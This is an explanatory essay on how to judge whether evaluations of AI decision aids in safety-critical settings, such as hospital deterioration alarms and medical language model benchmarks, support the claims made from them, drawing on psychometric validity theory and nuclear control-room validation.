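# Validity of evaluations of AI decision aids in safety-critical settings

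## What AI decision aids are and what makes an evaluation valid

An AI decision aid is an AI system whose output informs a person's decision. The output may be a prediction, an alert, a recommendation or an answer to a question. A safety-critical setting is one in which a wrong decision can cause death, injury or major damage, so people usually want to test an aid before they rely on it there. They then draw a conclusion from the test score, such as that the aid is accurate or that nurses work more safely with it. The evaluation is valid if the score supports that conclusion.

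Two older bodies of work help with planning or judging such a test. Psychologists have argued for about a century over what test scores mean. Human factors engineers, who study how people work with machines, have developed methods for testing nuclear control rooms together with their crews. Neither group developed its concepts for today's AI, and some fit it better than others.

### Three aids, and one example with numbers

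*How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (AI Frontiers, 2025), an essay by researchers who test people and AI together, describes three imagined cases. In the first, an AI weather monitor misses a microburst, a sudden violent downdraught, while a passenger jet is on final approach, and the crew learn of it from their falling altitude. In the second, a night-shift nurse surrounded by mostly false alarms turns to a dashboard that rates patients' vital signs. It labels one patient as low risk although the patient's heart rate has been rising slowly for hours. In the third, a system that filters out irrelevant alarms in a thinly staffed nuclear control room labels a slow drop in coolant pressure as benign.

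In each case a person still makes the decision, but the aid has changed what that person looks at. A tester who examined only the software would record a missed event, but not what the crew, nurse or engineer then failed to do, which is where much of the danger lies.

Suppose a hospital ward installs an alarm that reads each patient's vital signs and shows nurses the percentage risk that the patient will soon need emergency care. The alarm alerts nurses when the risk exceeds a threshold the hospital has chosen. On this ward, 2% of patients will soon need emergency care. At the chosen threshold, the alarm flags 80% of those patients (its sensitivity) and does not alert for 90% of the others (its specificity).

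So 20 out of 1,000 patients will need emergency care. The alarm flags 16 of them and misses 4. It also wrongly flags 98 of the other 980. Nurses therefore see 114 alerts, of which 16, or about one in seven, are genuine.

### What a test can score

Those figures describe the alarm alone. A tester can calculate them from old patient records and a list of who deteriorated, without involving a nurse. A second kind of test measures joint performance, which is how well the nurse and alarm do together, such as whether the nurse goes to the right bedside. The hospital mainly cares about the outcome, such as fewer deaths on the ward. After the nurse's decision, that outcome still depends on a doctor coming, a bed being free and the treatment working. If a ward has no doctor at night, an alarm could improve every nurse's judgment without saving any patients.

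A good score for the AI alone is a poor guide to how well people perform with its help. *Beyond "AI Helps Humans"* (2026) reanalysed two studies in which clinicians judged the same cases with and without AI support and the researchers also recorded the model's own answer. The data cover 6 clinical settings and 8,723 reads (a read is one clinician's judgment of one case). In every setting, assisted clinicians did better than unassisted clinicians but worse than the model alone. For melanoma, across 1,508 reads, assistance raised the clinicians' score by 0.084 but left it 0.021 below the model's. The 0.021 gap is just under two standard errors, so it could be due to chance, but chance is a less plausible explanation for the same ordering in all six settings.

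The order was different on a coding benchmark that the same paper cites, where the AI agent alone passed 0.67% of tasks, people alone passed 18.89%, and the two together passed 31.11%. Nobody could have predicted both patterns from the AI's score alone. AI Frontiers describes an experiment in which nurses and an algorithm seemed to have complementary strengths when tested separately, but misleading predictions led the nurses into errors on cases they handled easily without help.

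### Measurement, evaluation and claim

*Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) separates three steps that people often confuse. A measurement assigns a value to some property of a system. An evaluation interprets one or more measurements in context. A claim is the statement about the system that the evaluation is meant to support. For the ward alarm, "it flagged 16 of 20 deteriorating patients" is a measurement, and "it finds most of the patients on this ward who are about to deteriorate" is an evaluation. "It makes the ward safer" is a claim, and supporting it would take much more evidence than the count of 16.

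How far a claim goes beyond the test results depends partly on what the claim is about. Salaudeen and colleagues distinguish a criterion, which can be observed directly, from a construct, which cannot. The number of cardiac arrests on a ward is a criterion, while decision quality is a construct that a tester has to infer from things such as correct choices, time taken and missed warnings. In their example, an AI system's success on olympiad problems is fair evidence that it can also solve textbook linear algebra questions. It is much weaker evidence that the system reasons like a human expert, because expert reasoning includes a good deal that olympiad problems don't require.

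Testers need more evidence for a claim the further it goes beyond what they measured. Salaudeen and colleagues conclude that a score that fails to support an ambitious claim may still support a modest one, a principle that testers of decision aids could well adopt. The alarm's 80% sensitivity is decent evidence of how well it detects cases among similar patients in the same hospital's records, but it doesn't show whether using the alarm is safe.

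### Reliability and validity

*Reliability in Educational Measurement* (2026), a chapter in the fifth edition of the handbook *Educational Measurement*, defines reliability as the consistency of scores over replications of a measurement procedure. Coston, Kawakami and colleagues (2022), in *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms*, use the term more broadly. They apply it to predictive models as well as to tests, and count a change in the population a model serves as a threat to reliability. This wider use can cause confusion, because an aid's test score can be repeatable even while the aid is becoming outdated.

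A score can also be repeatable without measuring what matters. Plain accuracy is the share of patients whom the ward alarm classifies correctly. The alarm gets 16 plus 882 right out of 1,000, or 89.8%. An alarm that never sounds is wrong about the 20 patients in danger and right about the other 980, so it scores 98%. It would score close to 98% again on another thousand patients next month, since chance moves the figure by only about half a percentage point (one standard error). Accuracy is highly reliable here, but it is worthless as a measure of how well an alarm finds patients in danger, because it ranks an alarm that never sounds above one that catches 16 out of 20.

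Sensitivity is much closer to what the hospital wants to know, but it is far less stable. It is calculated from the 20 patients who deteriorated, so its standard error is about nine percentage points. Testers who choose a measure for its stability may well choose the wrong one. Reliability still matters, because a score that varies widely between tests cannot support a strong claim, but it is far from enough to establish validity.

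### How the idea of validity developed

Many psychologists long treated a test's validity as its correlation with an outside criterion. An intelligence test, for instance, was valid if its scores agreed with teachers' judgments of their pupils. Between 1950 and 1954, a committee of the American Psychological Association tried to specify what test makers should investigate before publishing a test, and found that correlation with a criterion was not enough. It listed four kinds of validity. Predictive and concurrent validity both rest on correlation with a criterion, which the tester observes later for predictive validity and at about the same time for concurrent validity. Content validity rests on showing that the test items fairly sample the material that interests the tester. The fourth kind, construct validity, was new, and committee members Cronbach and Meehl set it out at length in *Construct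 Validity in Psychological Tests* (1955).

Cronbach and Meehl give the example of a test whose scores correlate 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they have failed an exam. If the tester only wants to predict sweating, that correlation is all the evidence needed. But if the tester claims that the test measures proneness to anxiety, a critic can reply that it measures academic ambition, and the correlation is not enough to show who is right. Other evidence can, such as whether friends of high scorers consider them tense, whether high scorers' palms also sweat at threats unrelated to exams, and whether the scores are unrelated to vocational aims, as they should be if the test does not measure ambition. Cronbach and Meehl argued that evaluators face this problem whenever no available criterion or body of content fully defines the quality they want to measure. Decision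 quality plainly has no such definition.

They also noticed that a test can turn out to be better than the criterion first used to validate it. People first trusted thermometers because the readings agreed with their own sense of hot and cold, but nobody now corrects a thermometer by touch. Anyone who scores an AI system against expert opinion should likewise consider that the system may be more accurate than the experts.

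Samuel Messick, a psychologist at the Educational Testing Service, extended this argument. *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995) treats validity as a property of the meaning people give a score and the actions they take because of it, never of the test itself, so the same score can be valid for one use and invalid for another. Messick made content and criterion evidence part of construct validity, and added the consequences of using the test. He also named two problems that he thought were present in every assessment. Construct underrepresentation means that the test leaves out part of what it should measure, as when a trial of the ward alarm measures whether nurses spot trouble but not how fast they respond. Construct-irrelevant variance means that something irrelevant affects the scores, such as how familiar each nurse is with the software that displays the test charts.

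A version of this view became the profession's official one in the *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, published jointly by the American Educational Research Association (AERA), the American Psychological Association (APA) and the National Council on Measurement in Education (NCME). Their *History of the Standards* lists editions from 1966 to 2014, and a committee is now working on the next. The *Standards* define validity as how strongly theory and evidence back a particular reading of the scores when people put a test to a given use. Shepard (2016) calls this a consensus definition and stresses that it treats interpretation and use as one idea. Some researchers disagree, including Denny Borsboom and colleagues, who treat validity as a property of the test itself.

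On the consensus view, anyone who calls a test of a hospital alarm valid has to say what the result is supposed to show and what the hospital will do with it. For example, a trial might justify using the alarm as a second check on nurses' rounds without justifying a cut to the rounds.

The *Standards* now describe validity as a single concept supported by several kinds of evidence. The older names for types of validity are still used because they are convenient, and Salaudeen and colleagues deliberately keep the types separate when judging AI. The terms internal and external validity come from research on experiments, and ecological validity is a useful additional term for how realistic a test is.

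| Term | Meaning | A question about the ward alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Content validity | How well the cases and tasks in a test cover what the claim is about | Do the test charts include slow declines as well as sudden collapses? |
| Criterion validity | How well a test score agrees with, or predicts, an outcome that people accept as the standard | Do nurses who score well in the test also get help to more deteriorating patients on the ward? |
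| Construct validity | How far evidence supports reading a score as a measure of the intended construct | Does a nurse's rating of concern reflect good judgment, or mere agreement with the percentage on the screen? |
| Internal validity | How far a study's conclusion holds within the study itself | Did the alarm cause the improvement, or did the nurses who had it also have fewer patients? |
| External validity | How far the conclusion holds for other people, places and times | Will a result from a city teaching hospital hold in a rural one with older patients? |
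| Ecological validity | How closely the users, tasks and conditions of a test resemble those of real use | Did the nurses in the test face interruptions, other patients and false alarms? |

Ecological validity is how closely a study resembles the real setting, while external validity is whether its findings hold in other settings. A trial on a real ward with real nurses has high ecological validity, but its findings may still not hold at another hospital. Resemblance does help, though. Coston and colleagues relay three ways to strengthen external validity, which are choosing tasks that match the work in the field, choosing participants similar to the people who do that work, and checking whether people behave in the study as they do on the job. The check on behaviour is important because a test can look realistic and still change how people act.

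### The control-room tradition

Nuclear engineers can test a control room by staging an accident for a crew in a full-scale simulator and inferring what would happen in a real plant, where they cannot cause accidents for a test. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which reviews how well new plant designs suit their operators, asked for such tests in its 1994 review model but gave only general criteria for judging them. *Integrated System Validation* (O'Hara, Stubler and colleagues, 1997), Brookhaven National Laboratory report NUREG/CR-6393, supplied more detailed criteria. The "integrated system" is the hardware, the software and the crew together.

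The method grew out of a criticism of how engineers validated complex systems. Engineers had traditionally called a system validated once they had shown that its components were reliable. In *Validating Cognitive Support for Operators of Complex Human-Machine Systems*, O'Hara and Wachtel object that reliable components do not guarantee that the whole system works well, because this approach ignores how hardware, software and people interact. Scoring an AI system without its user has the same flaw, since it leaves out how the two interact.

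In the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, operators drew the wrong conclusion from a correct reading. A relief valve stuck open, water drained away, and pressure fell until water in the reactor flashed to steam. The steam forced water up into a connected tank, the pressuriser, whose level operators used to judge how much water the reactor held. The tank's level was indeed high, but the operators wrongly concluded that the reactor had too much water when its core was short of cooling. O'Hara and colleagues quote an operator's later testimony: "Hardly any of the measurements that we have are direct indications." They likewise treat plant safety as what psychologists would call a construct, something that reviewers have to infer from evidence because nobody can observe it directly.

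Strictly, they add, nobody can prove a design valid. A design can only survive serious attempts to show that it fails, and the survival counts for something only if the tests license a defensible inference to the working plant. Four forms of validity support that inference:

- System representation validity is the degree to which the tests include the features of the real system that matter in operation, from the plant model and the displays to the crew and the events they face.
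- Performance representation validity is the degree to which the measures capture the aspects of performance that matter for safety.
- Test design validity is the degree to which the conduct of the tests leaves the link between the system and its observed performance free of distortion.
- Statistical conclusion validity concerns whether the data show that performance meets the set criteria, and whether that result would hold beyond the sample.

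O'Hara and colleagues adapted the four types of validity from a 1979 book by Thomas Cook and Donald Campbell on experiments outside the laboratory. They equate system representation with external validity. In practice, it also covers much of content validity, because testers have to sample the events, and of ecological validity, because the simulator has to be lifelike. They equate performance representation with construct validity. They point out that skilled operators can often compensate for a bad design, so the simulated plant may stay safe while the crew is close to overload, and a test that records only the state of the plant will miss this. The same point applies to AI decision aids. They equate test design with internal validity. If the least experienced crews always draw the hardest scenarios, a poor result could be due to either the crews' inexperience or the scenarios' difficulty.

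Statistical conclusion validity keeps the name Cook and Campbell gave it. The closest concept in psychological testing is reliability, since both concern whether repeating the test would give the same answer. "Criterion" means an outcome to predict in psychological testing but a standard to meet in control-room engineering.

According to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency (2021), the American regulator still uses the criteria in its current review guide, which dates from 2012, to judge how applicants validate integrated systems. Five experts ranked this kind of validation first among topics needing further guidance.

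None of the four forms corresponds to criterion validity. This is understandable because, as O'Hara and colleagues point out, engineers can compare simulator results with real operation only for a limited set of normal events. For accidents, they have to argue that the results would hold in real operation. By contrast, a hospital where 20 in every thousand patients need emergency care can find out fairly soon whether nurses who did well with the alarm in a test also do well with it on the ward.

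## Stating the claim and defining what is to be measured

Testers should write down the claim before they choose cases or a scoring method. "The alarm works" is too vague to test. A usable claim names the users, the setting, the decision and the comparison, such as "When a patient on this hospital's general wards will soon need emergency care, nurses who see the alarm's percentage call a doctor sooner than nurses who don't." Testers cannot settle this claim with old patient records, because the nurses in those records never saw the alarm.

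A hospital that is thinking of buying an alarm usually starts with the vendor's test results and has to decide what claims they support. The procedure that Salaudeen and colleagues propose can start from either a claim or the evidence.

### From the claim to the evidence

Testers first decide whether the claim is about a criterion or a construct, then ask whether the test measured it. If it didn't, they ask whether the score supports the claim directly or only through an intermediate construct. For instance, someone who claims that nurses with high simulator scores will miss fewer patients may be assuming that the simulator measures good judgment and that good judgment carries over to the ward.

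The kind of claim determines what evidence the tester needs. Every claim needs evidence that the test covered its subject properly and that the result holds where people will use the aid. A claim about an observable outcome other than the one tested also needs evidence that the score predicts that outcome. A claim about a construct also needs evidence that the score reflects the construct and not something that accompanies it.

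Salaudeen and colleagues apply this to GPQA, a benchmark of graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. A high score is reasonable evidence that an AI system can answer other questions of that kind, because experts wrote the questions, although they may have neglected some subfields. It is weaker evidence that the system can answer scientific questions in general, because the benchmark's creators did not check whether scores predict results on tests such as real graduate exams. It is even weaker evidence of general reasoning, because a system could do well by memorising a great deal of science.

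A claim needs stronger evidence the further it goes beyond what was measured and the more harm a mistake would do. Salaudeen and colleagues would require independent replication for a claim about medical triage but accept lighter evidence for one about puzzle games.

Listing every inference between score and claim is tedious, but testers who skip it can be badly wrong. *Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions* (Raman, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed a randomised trial of large language models (LLMs) as medical assistants. The models identified the right condition 95% of the time when given complete case descriptions written by doctors. People who consulted the models in conversation identified it 34% of the time, no better than people without a model.

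Raman and colleagues divided this fall of 61 percentage points into steps. Replacing the doctors' descriptions with single messages written by patients lowered the models' score from 95% to 83%, and moving from single messages to conversations lowered it to 64%. They attribute the remaining 30 points to the user, not the model, making the final decision. Because that figure is a remainder, it also includes anything the earlier steps failed to capture, and the sizes of the first two steps depend on their order. Even so, this rough split shows testers that a more realistic benchmark could have revealed about half of the fall, but only a study of users could have revealed the rest.

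One suggestion is that benchmark designers state publicly who wrote the cases, whether each case contains all the necessary information, whether the model's answer counts as the final decision, and what outcome the score records. A hospital could then check which of those conditions hold on its own wards.

### Four claims about the ward alarm

People could cite the alarm's 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity to support at least four claims, each stronger than the one before.

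| Claim | What it is about | Evidence needed | What accuracy on old records leaves unsupported |
|---|---|---|---|
| The alarm predicts a recorded event, such as an emergency call | A criterion, the same one the test measured | Results from patients and wards like those where the hospital will use it | Whether the result holds on other wards or next year |
| It detects deterioration | A construct | Agreement with other signs that patients are getting worse, such as doctors' blind review of their charts | Whether the alarm responds to the patient's condition or to how staff behave |
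| It improves nurses' decisions | A construct | A comparison of nurses with and without the alarm, using a defensible measure of decision quality | What nurses do with the percentage |
| It reduces deaths | A criterion, but not the one the test measured | A comparison of deaths with and without the alarm | Whether help arrives in time and the treatment works |

The step from the first claim to the second looks small. But an emergency call appears in the records only because somebody made it. If worried staff take more readings and also make more calls, an alarm could predict calls well by picking up the extra readings, and would then fail on the patients nobody was worried about. (Outcome records can also be plainly wrong, which is a separate problem.)

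The first and last claims are both about things people can count, but the last is much harder to support. Of 1,000 patients, 20 will need emergency care, and the alarm flags 16 of them. Suppose nurses would have noticed 12 of those 16 in time anyway, so the alarm can help only the other 4. If nurses act on half of those 4 alerts, 2 patients get help sooner. If earlier help saves one such patient in four, the alarm prevents one death for every 2,000 patients. The number of patients nurses would have noticed anyway, the share of alerts they act on and the share of patients saved by earlier help are all assumptions here. The hospital would need to know all three, and it cannot get any of them from the accuracy score. Another alarm with the same sensitivity might flag only patients the nurses had already noticed, and so save nobody. It could even do harm if nurses assumed that the 4 patients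 it failed to flag were safe.

### From a broad concept to a score

"Deterioration" and "decision quality" mean different things to different people, so testers have to settle on a meaning before they can measure either. Political scientists have the same trouble with words like "democracy". In *Measurement Validity* (2002), Adcock and Collier argued for separating disputes about what a concept means from problems in measuring it. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, adapted their framework to generative AI. It has four levels:

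- The background concept is the whole range of meanings that people attach to a term.
- The systematised concept is the explicit definition that the tester adopts.
- The measurement instrument is the procedure that produces scores, including its instructions and scoring rules.
- The measurements are the scores themselves.

For ward nurses, the background concept of decision quality might include whether they go to the right patient, how quickly they act, what they tell the doctor and how many needless calls they make. A tester could define it as the percentage of patients in danger for whom the nurse calls a doctor within 15 minutes of the first warning sign, and the percentage of other patients for whom the nurse makes no call. The instrument might be 40 simulated charts, a clock and a rule for scoring calls. The measurements would be each nurse's two percentages.

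Errors can occur at every step. The definition may leave out part of the concept, as this one does by ignoring what the nurse tells the doctor. Wallach and colleagues give the example of measuring text that demeans social groups. Members of those groups might object that the tester's definition omits the habit of calling disabled people "inspirational". The instrument may also fail to match the definition. If the clock starts when the alarm sounds instead of at the first warning sign, the score will leave out any delay caused by the alarm itself. Wallach and colleagues mention a subtler fault, a software bug that leaves one component out of the total.

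A sound instrument can still produce misleading scores if testers use it on the wrong people, such as day-shift volunteers when the claim is about night staff. Readers may also take the scores to mean more than the definition covers, for instance by calling them a measure of safety.

Writing the definition down separately lets nurses and patients object to it without having to understand the scoring software. It also helps testers work out why two instruments give different scores. If the instruments share a definition, at least one is faulty, but if their definitions differ, that alone may explain the different scores.

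Wallach and colleagues write that AI researchers often go straight from the background concept to the instrument, and cite as examples StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, two widely used benchmarks of stereotyping in language models. Both relied on online workers who were given only a general definition, so the workers had to decide for themselves whether a true generalisation about a group counts as a stereotype. A panel of doctors told to rate "appropriate care" without further explanation would likewise have to decide what the term covers.

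### What a score leaves out and what it lets in

Messick described two problems that account for many failures to measure a concept accurately. In construct underrepresentation, the test omits part of the construct. In construct-irrelevant variance, something outside the construct affects the scores.

*Medical Large Language Model Benchmarks Should Prioritize Construct Validity* (Alaa, Hartvigsen and colleagues, 2025) uses the Beck Depression Inventory, a questionnaire from the 1960s, to show how a test can omit part of what it is meant to measure. A researcher compared the questionnaire with the nine diagnostic criteria in use in 1982 and found that it covered six well, two partly and one, agitation, not at all. Licensing exams may have a similar gap when people use them to test medical AI. The review *A roadmap for medical large language models* (2026) warns that high exam scores can reflect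 strong recall and overestimate clinical reasoning.

Raman and colleagues describe health workers who used a language model while deciding which patients to test for conditions such as malaria. The workers reconsidered their decisions and had a higher opinion of the notes they wrote with the model's help, but they became no better at testing the patients who needed it. Their opinion of the notes was a poor measure of decision quality because it did not reflect whether the right patients got tested.

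Construct-irrelevant variance could easily enter a trial of the ward alarm. Suppose senior nurses grade each decision and can see the percentage the alarm displayed. They may give higher marks to colleagues who followed the alarm, even when it was wrong. The score would then partly measure obedience, and an alarm that only made nurses more obedient would appear to improve their judgment. Hiding the percentage from the graders removes this problem and takes almost no effort.

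Whether an influence on a score is irrelevant depends on the claim being tested, so evaluators can't sort relevant influences from irrelevant ones until they have written the claim down. In the trial that Raman and colleagues reanalysed, the models scored 12 points lower when patients rather than doctors wrote the messages. If the claim is that a model has medical knowledge, patients' unclear wording is irrelevant, because it can lower the score even when the model has the knowledge. If the claim is that the model can help patients, it needs to cope with unclear wording, and a test that uses only tidy descriptions doesn't measure this.

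### Testing a measure of decision quality

Testers have no true value to compare a decision-quality score against, so they can check whether the score relates to other measures as it should. Convergent evidence shows that the score agrees with other measures of the same or a closely related construct. Discriminant evidence shows that it does not agree too closely with measures of different things.

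For the 40-chart test, a tester could ask experienced nurses to observe the participants on ordinary shifts and rate their judgment without seeing their test scores. The tester could also measure how familiar each participant is with the chart software and how often each one calls a doctor regardless of the patient's condition. It would be encouraging if the test scores correlated 0.6 with the observers' ratings and 0.1 with familiarity with the software. If those correlations were reversed, the test would mainly be measuring computer skills. A strong correlation with the number of calls would also be a bad sign, because a nurse who calls a doctor for every patient will catch every patient in danger without showing any judgment.

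Agreement with the alarm is harder to interpret. The alarm classifies most patients correctly, so a nurse with good judgment will usually agree with it, and some correlation between judgment and agreement is to be expected. Wallach and colleagues make the same point about hostile text and text that demeans a social group. The two overlap, so a tester should be suspicious if their scores are nearly identical or completely different. To separate judgment from obedience, the test must include enough charts on which the alarm is wrong.

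Agreement between measures can also mislead. Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee (2026) point out in *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* that indicators may agree because they share an institutional bias. If the observers trained the nurses and wrote the scoring rule, a high correlation may show only that the observers' opinions are consistent. Observers from another hospital would provide better evidence. Wallach and colleagues also suggest checking whether scores match something people already know. A test on which student nurses do as well as nurses with ten years' experience probably doesn't measure clinical judgment, although the fault could lie in the definition or the instrument.

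### How often benchmark designers do this

Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, reviewed how language model benchmarks handle these questions. They started with 46,114 papers from leading machine learning and language processing conferences held between 2018 and 2024. A keyword search reduced these to 2,189, and a language model screened out all but 522. A team of 29 experts then chose 445 benchmark papers and recorded how each defined its subject, chose its tasks, scored the answers and supported its claims.

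The review found that 78.2% of the papers defined what they were measuring, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested, so only about 41% of all the papers had a definition that most people in the field would accept. Of all the papers, 53.4% gave any evidence or argument that their benchmark was a valid measure, 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, and fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks. These percentages are approximate because two reviewers who read the same paper agreed only moderately well (a kappa of 0.524, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The review left out benchmarks published only by companies or in specialist journals, which would include many medical ones.

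Bean and colleagues make eight recommendations, and most apply to tests of decision aids with little change. Designers should define the phenomenon, keep unrelated skills from affecting the score, choose representative tasks, and explain the limits of any data they reuse. They should also check whether the test questions were in the model's training data, report statistical uncertainty, analyse the errors, and justify the benchmark as a measure of the phenomenon. Error analysis is especially useful for checking whether a test measures the intended construct. If most of an aid's failures come from the required answer format, the test is measuring the wrong thing. Bean and colleagues consider GSM8K, a benchmark of school mathematics problems, generally valid for school mathematics but less clearly so for "logical reasoning", because its problems also require reading comprehension.

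Medical benchmarks have similar weaknesses. Alaa and colleagues examined the 100 most cited papers on medical language models from the previous five years and found that 60% tested the models on benchmarks built from medical exams, while the other 40% used real hospital data. Chen, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Leaderboard*, rated 56 medical benchmarks against 46 criteria. A language model proposed the ratings, and three researchers with experience in clinical informatics corrected them. Nearly all (98%) of the benchmarks stated their objectives, but 45% left safety and fairness out of their design, and 34% scored only one dimension, such as accuracy. Half followed no formal medical standard, such as the International Classification of Diseases, but that is a weaker criticism, since a test can measure something useful without one.

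These reviews show that, for many benchmarks, a reader has little basis for judging what the scores mean, though none shows that the scores are wrong. This uncertainty may be tolerable when researchers are comparing two versions of a model, but a hospital that uses such a score as evidence about its patients has to justify doing so itself.

### Whether successful prediction is enough

A practical tester may object that if the alarm reliably predicts which patients will need emergency care, the hospital can use it without a theory of deterioration. Salaudeen and colleagues have some sympathy with this view and cite Lissitz and Samuelsen, who argued in 2007 against treating every question about a test as a question about constructs. On this approach, a test that reliably predicts an outcome can be valid for that purpose even if nobody can say exactly what it measures. Cronbach and Meehl made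 the same allowance for a tester who only wants to predict sweaty palms.

The objection is right about the first of the four claims. If the hospital claims only that the alarm predicts emergency calls on its own wards, and keeps checking that it does, it needs no construct. The alarm also does not have to rely on the causes of deterioration. Mukundan and colleagues note that a symptom helps doctors diagnose a disease even though it is an effect of that disease.

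Hospitals need more from an alarm than correct forecasts. Mukundan and colleagues distinguish between making a forecast, interpreting it and acting on it, three steps that people tend to merge. In their example, an employer's system accurately predicts how long employees will stay. The employer takes a low forecast as a sign that an applicant lacks diligence, and rejects the applicant. The system's accuracy supports the forecast, but it doesn't show that the system measured diligence, since people also leave because of bad working conditions or better offers. It also doesn't show that rejecting such applicants improves anything, because the effect of that policy depends on how people respond. Mukundan and colleagues propose that institutions justify each step in a document called a Validity Case.

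The ward alarm involves the same steps. A nurse who sees "30%" has to decide what it means about the patient and then what to do. The hospital also has to interpret what happens next. If emergency calls rise by a quarter after it installs the alarm, the patients may be sicker, or the nurses may be noticing more of those who were always in danger. The alarm could predict the calls equally well in either case, but the hospital should respond very differently. Mukundan and colleagues give a parallel from epidemiology, where the same number of reported cases can come from many infections that doctors mostly miss or from fewer infections that they mostly detect. More data of the same kind cannot distinguish between the two explanations, so the hospital has to measure something else, such as how ill patients are when the calls are made.

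Some constructs can be defined clearly. Mukundan and colleagues give the example of AI systems that detect diabetic retinopathy, a disease of the retina, from photographs of the eye. Doctors have a clear definition of the disease and know what it looks like, so good agreement with eye specialists' diagnoses is strong evidence that such a system detects it. The further claim that a clinic should base its referrals on the system needs evidence from similar clinics.

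A large trial that counted deaths would be the best evidence for the fourth claim, and a hospital could run one without first defining constructs such as decision quality. However, if the alarm prevents one death for every 2,000 patients, the trial would have to be enormous. If it found no reduction in deaths, the hospital would need to have measured the steps in between to find out whether the alarm had missed patients, the nurses had ignored it or no doctor had come.

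## Checking the reference answers and the graders

Testers score an AI decision aid against reference answers, such as recorded outcomes, diagnoses or expert opinions. If those answers are wrong, a good aid can fail and a bad one can pass, and testers cannot detect the mistake from the score. After writing down the claim, testers therefore need to find out where the answers came from.

A team testing a ward alarm for deterioration may well use transfer to intensive care as the reference answer, because hospitals record transfers but rarely record deterioration itself. Suppose 100 of 5,000 ward patients deteriorate and 60 of them go to intensive care. The other 40 stay on the ward, perhaps because no bed is free or they are too frail to benefit. Another 20 patients go to intensive care for unrelated reasons, such as monitoring after planned surgery.

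A model that predicts transfer perfectly flags 80 patients. It finds 60 of the 100 deteriorations (60%), and 60 of its 80 flags are right (75%). It still gets a perfect score on the test, because it flagged every transferred patient and nobody else. A model that detects deterioration perfectly scores worse. It flags 100 patients, including 60 of the 80 transfers (75%), so only 60% of its flags are counted as correct. A hospital that chose between the two models by their scores would buy the first, which misses 40 deteriorations that the second detects.

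Transfers also depend on how many beds a hospital has. *Influence of ICU-bed availability on ICU admission decisions* compared four intensive care units where beds were usually available with six where they were scarce. Over 90 days, the well-supplied units admitted 80.1% of the patients they considered and the others admitted 61.6%. Differences between the patients may explain part of the gap, but a model trained on transfers will probably still learn something about bed supply as well as illness.

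### Auditing a record

Coston and colleagues suggest imagining an oracle that can answer anything about the future, and deciding what to ask it. For the ward alarm, the question might be "Will this patient become dangerously ill in the next 12 hours if nobody steps in?" Testers can then work out how far the available records fall short of the oracle's answer:

1. What did someone actually record? The time of a transfer depends on when a bed became free, so it may be hours later than the deterioration.
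2. Who recorded it, and why? A clerk choosing a billing code has different reasons for picking a diagnosis from a doctor treating the patient.
3. Which people have a record? Blood results exist only for patients whose doctors ordered a blood test.
4. What else could have produced the entry, or its absence? If a nurse gives fluids early and the patient recovers, the record shows no emergency, and the test counts a correct warning as a false alarm. (Once the alarm is in use, its own alerts can have this effect.)
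5. Does a sample of entries stand up to better evidence, such as a full chart review by clinicians who cannot see the aid's output?

Mukundan and colleagues distinguish three faults that an audit can uncover: a record may be inaccurate, it may accurately record the wrong thing, or it may cover only some of the people the claim is about. Cleaning up the data fixes only inaccuracy. For example, a hospital could correct every transfer time in its files, but those files would still record transfers even if the claim is about something else.

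### Proxy labels

A proxy label is a recorded quantity used in place of one that nobody recorded. Developers in the United States wanted to find patients who needed a high level of care, and trained their tool on past insurance claims. *Burying the Lead*, by Kernahan, Bartels and colleagues, cites this tool as one that did not predict what its developers intended. Medical spending depends on the care people receive as well as on how ill they are. Coston and colleagues note that because Black patients received worse care, their medical costs systematically understated how ill they were.

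A bias shared by the model and the reference answers is harder to notice than random error. Random mistakes in the reference answers usually lower a good model's score, which may prompt someone to investigate. But if the model and the reference answers both understate the same patients' needs, they match and the score stays high.

Criminal courts have a similar problem. A judge deciding whether to release a defendant wants to know about future crimes, but the data record arrests. Mukundan and colleagues point out that an arrest record reflects surveillance, detection and recording as well as offending. If police arrest one group more often than another for the same behaviour, a model can predict re-arrest accurately and still be wrong about who reoffends.

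Some proxies are defensible. Coston and colleagues describe a tool used in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, that predicts whether a child welfare agency will remove a child from home. Its developers showed that children with high scores were also more likely to go to hospital with injuries. This is useful evidence because hospitals, not the agency, record the injuries. It would be stronger if every injured child were equally likely to reach a hospital.

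Developers sometimes use reference answers they know are unsuitable. In a study presented at a 2025 conference on AI and ethics, Kernahan and colleagues searched for papers on clinical decision aids that use the free text in patient records. The search covered January 2023 to June 2024 and returned 72 results. After removing duplicates and unsuitable papers, they analysed 10 tools. For each tool, they worked out what it would have to predict to serve its stated clinical goal and compared that with what it was trained to predict.

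They found a mismatch in three of the ten. One tool was supposed to sort ear, nose and throat referrals by a hospital's official criteria, but it learned from past decisions that did not always follow them. Another was supposed to find depression that doctors were missing in cancer patients, but its data counted the missed patients as not depressed. The third was supposed to choose the best treatment for back pain, but its data showed only which treatment patients were referred to, not whether the treatment worked.

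Kernahan and colleagues found no such fault in the other seven tools, but they lacked full access to the datasets, so this does not prove those tools valid. Ten papers from one area of medical AI are also too few to give a reliable rate. Even if they were a random sample, three in ten would be compatible with a true rate between about 11% and 60%.

All three development teams discussed the problem in their papers. They continued because the available data could serve other aims, such as finding out whether free text improves predictions. That is a reasonable aim, but their summaries obscured the limitation. The abstract of the back-pain paper still refers to "suggesting optimal treatments". Hospitals should therefore look for the reference answer in a paper's description of its data and not rely on the abstract.

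### Selective labels

Sometimes the record is accurate but exists only for people who received a particular decision, which researchers call selective labels. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) uses the example of bail. If a judge detains a defendant before trial, nobody learns whether that person would have come to court. Lenders never learn whether the applicants they rejected would have repaid.

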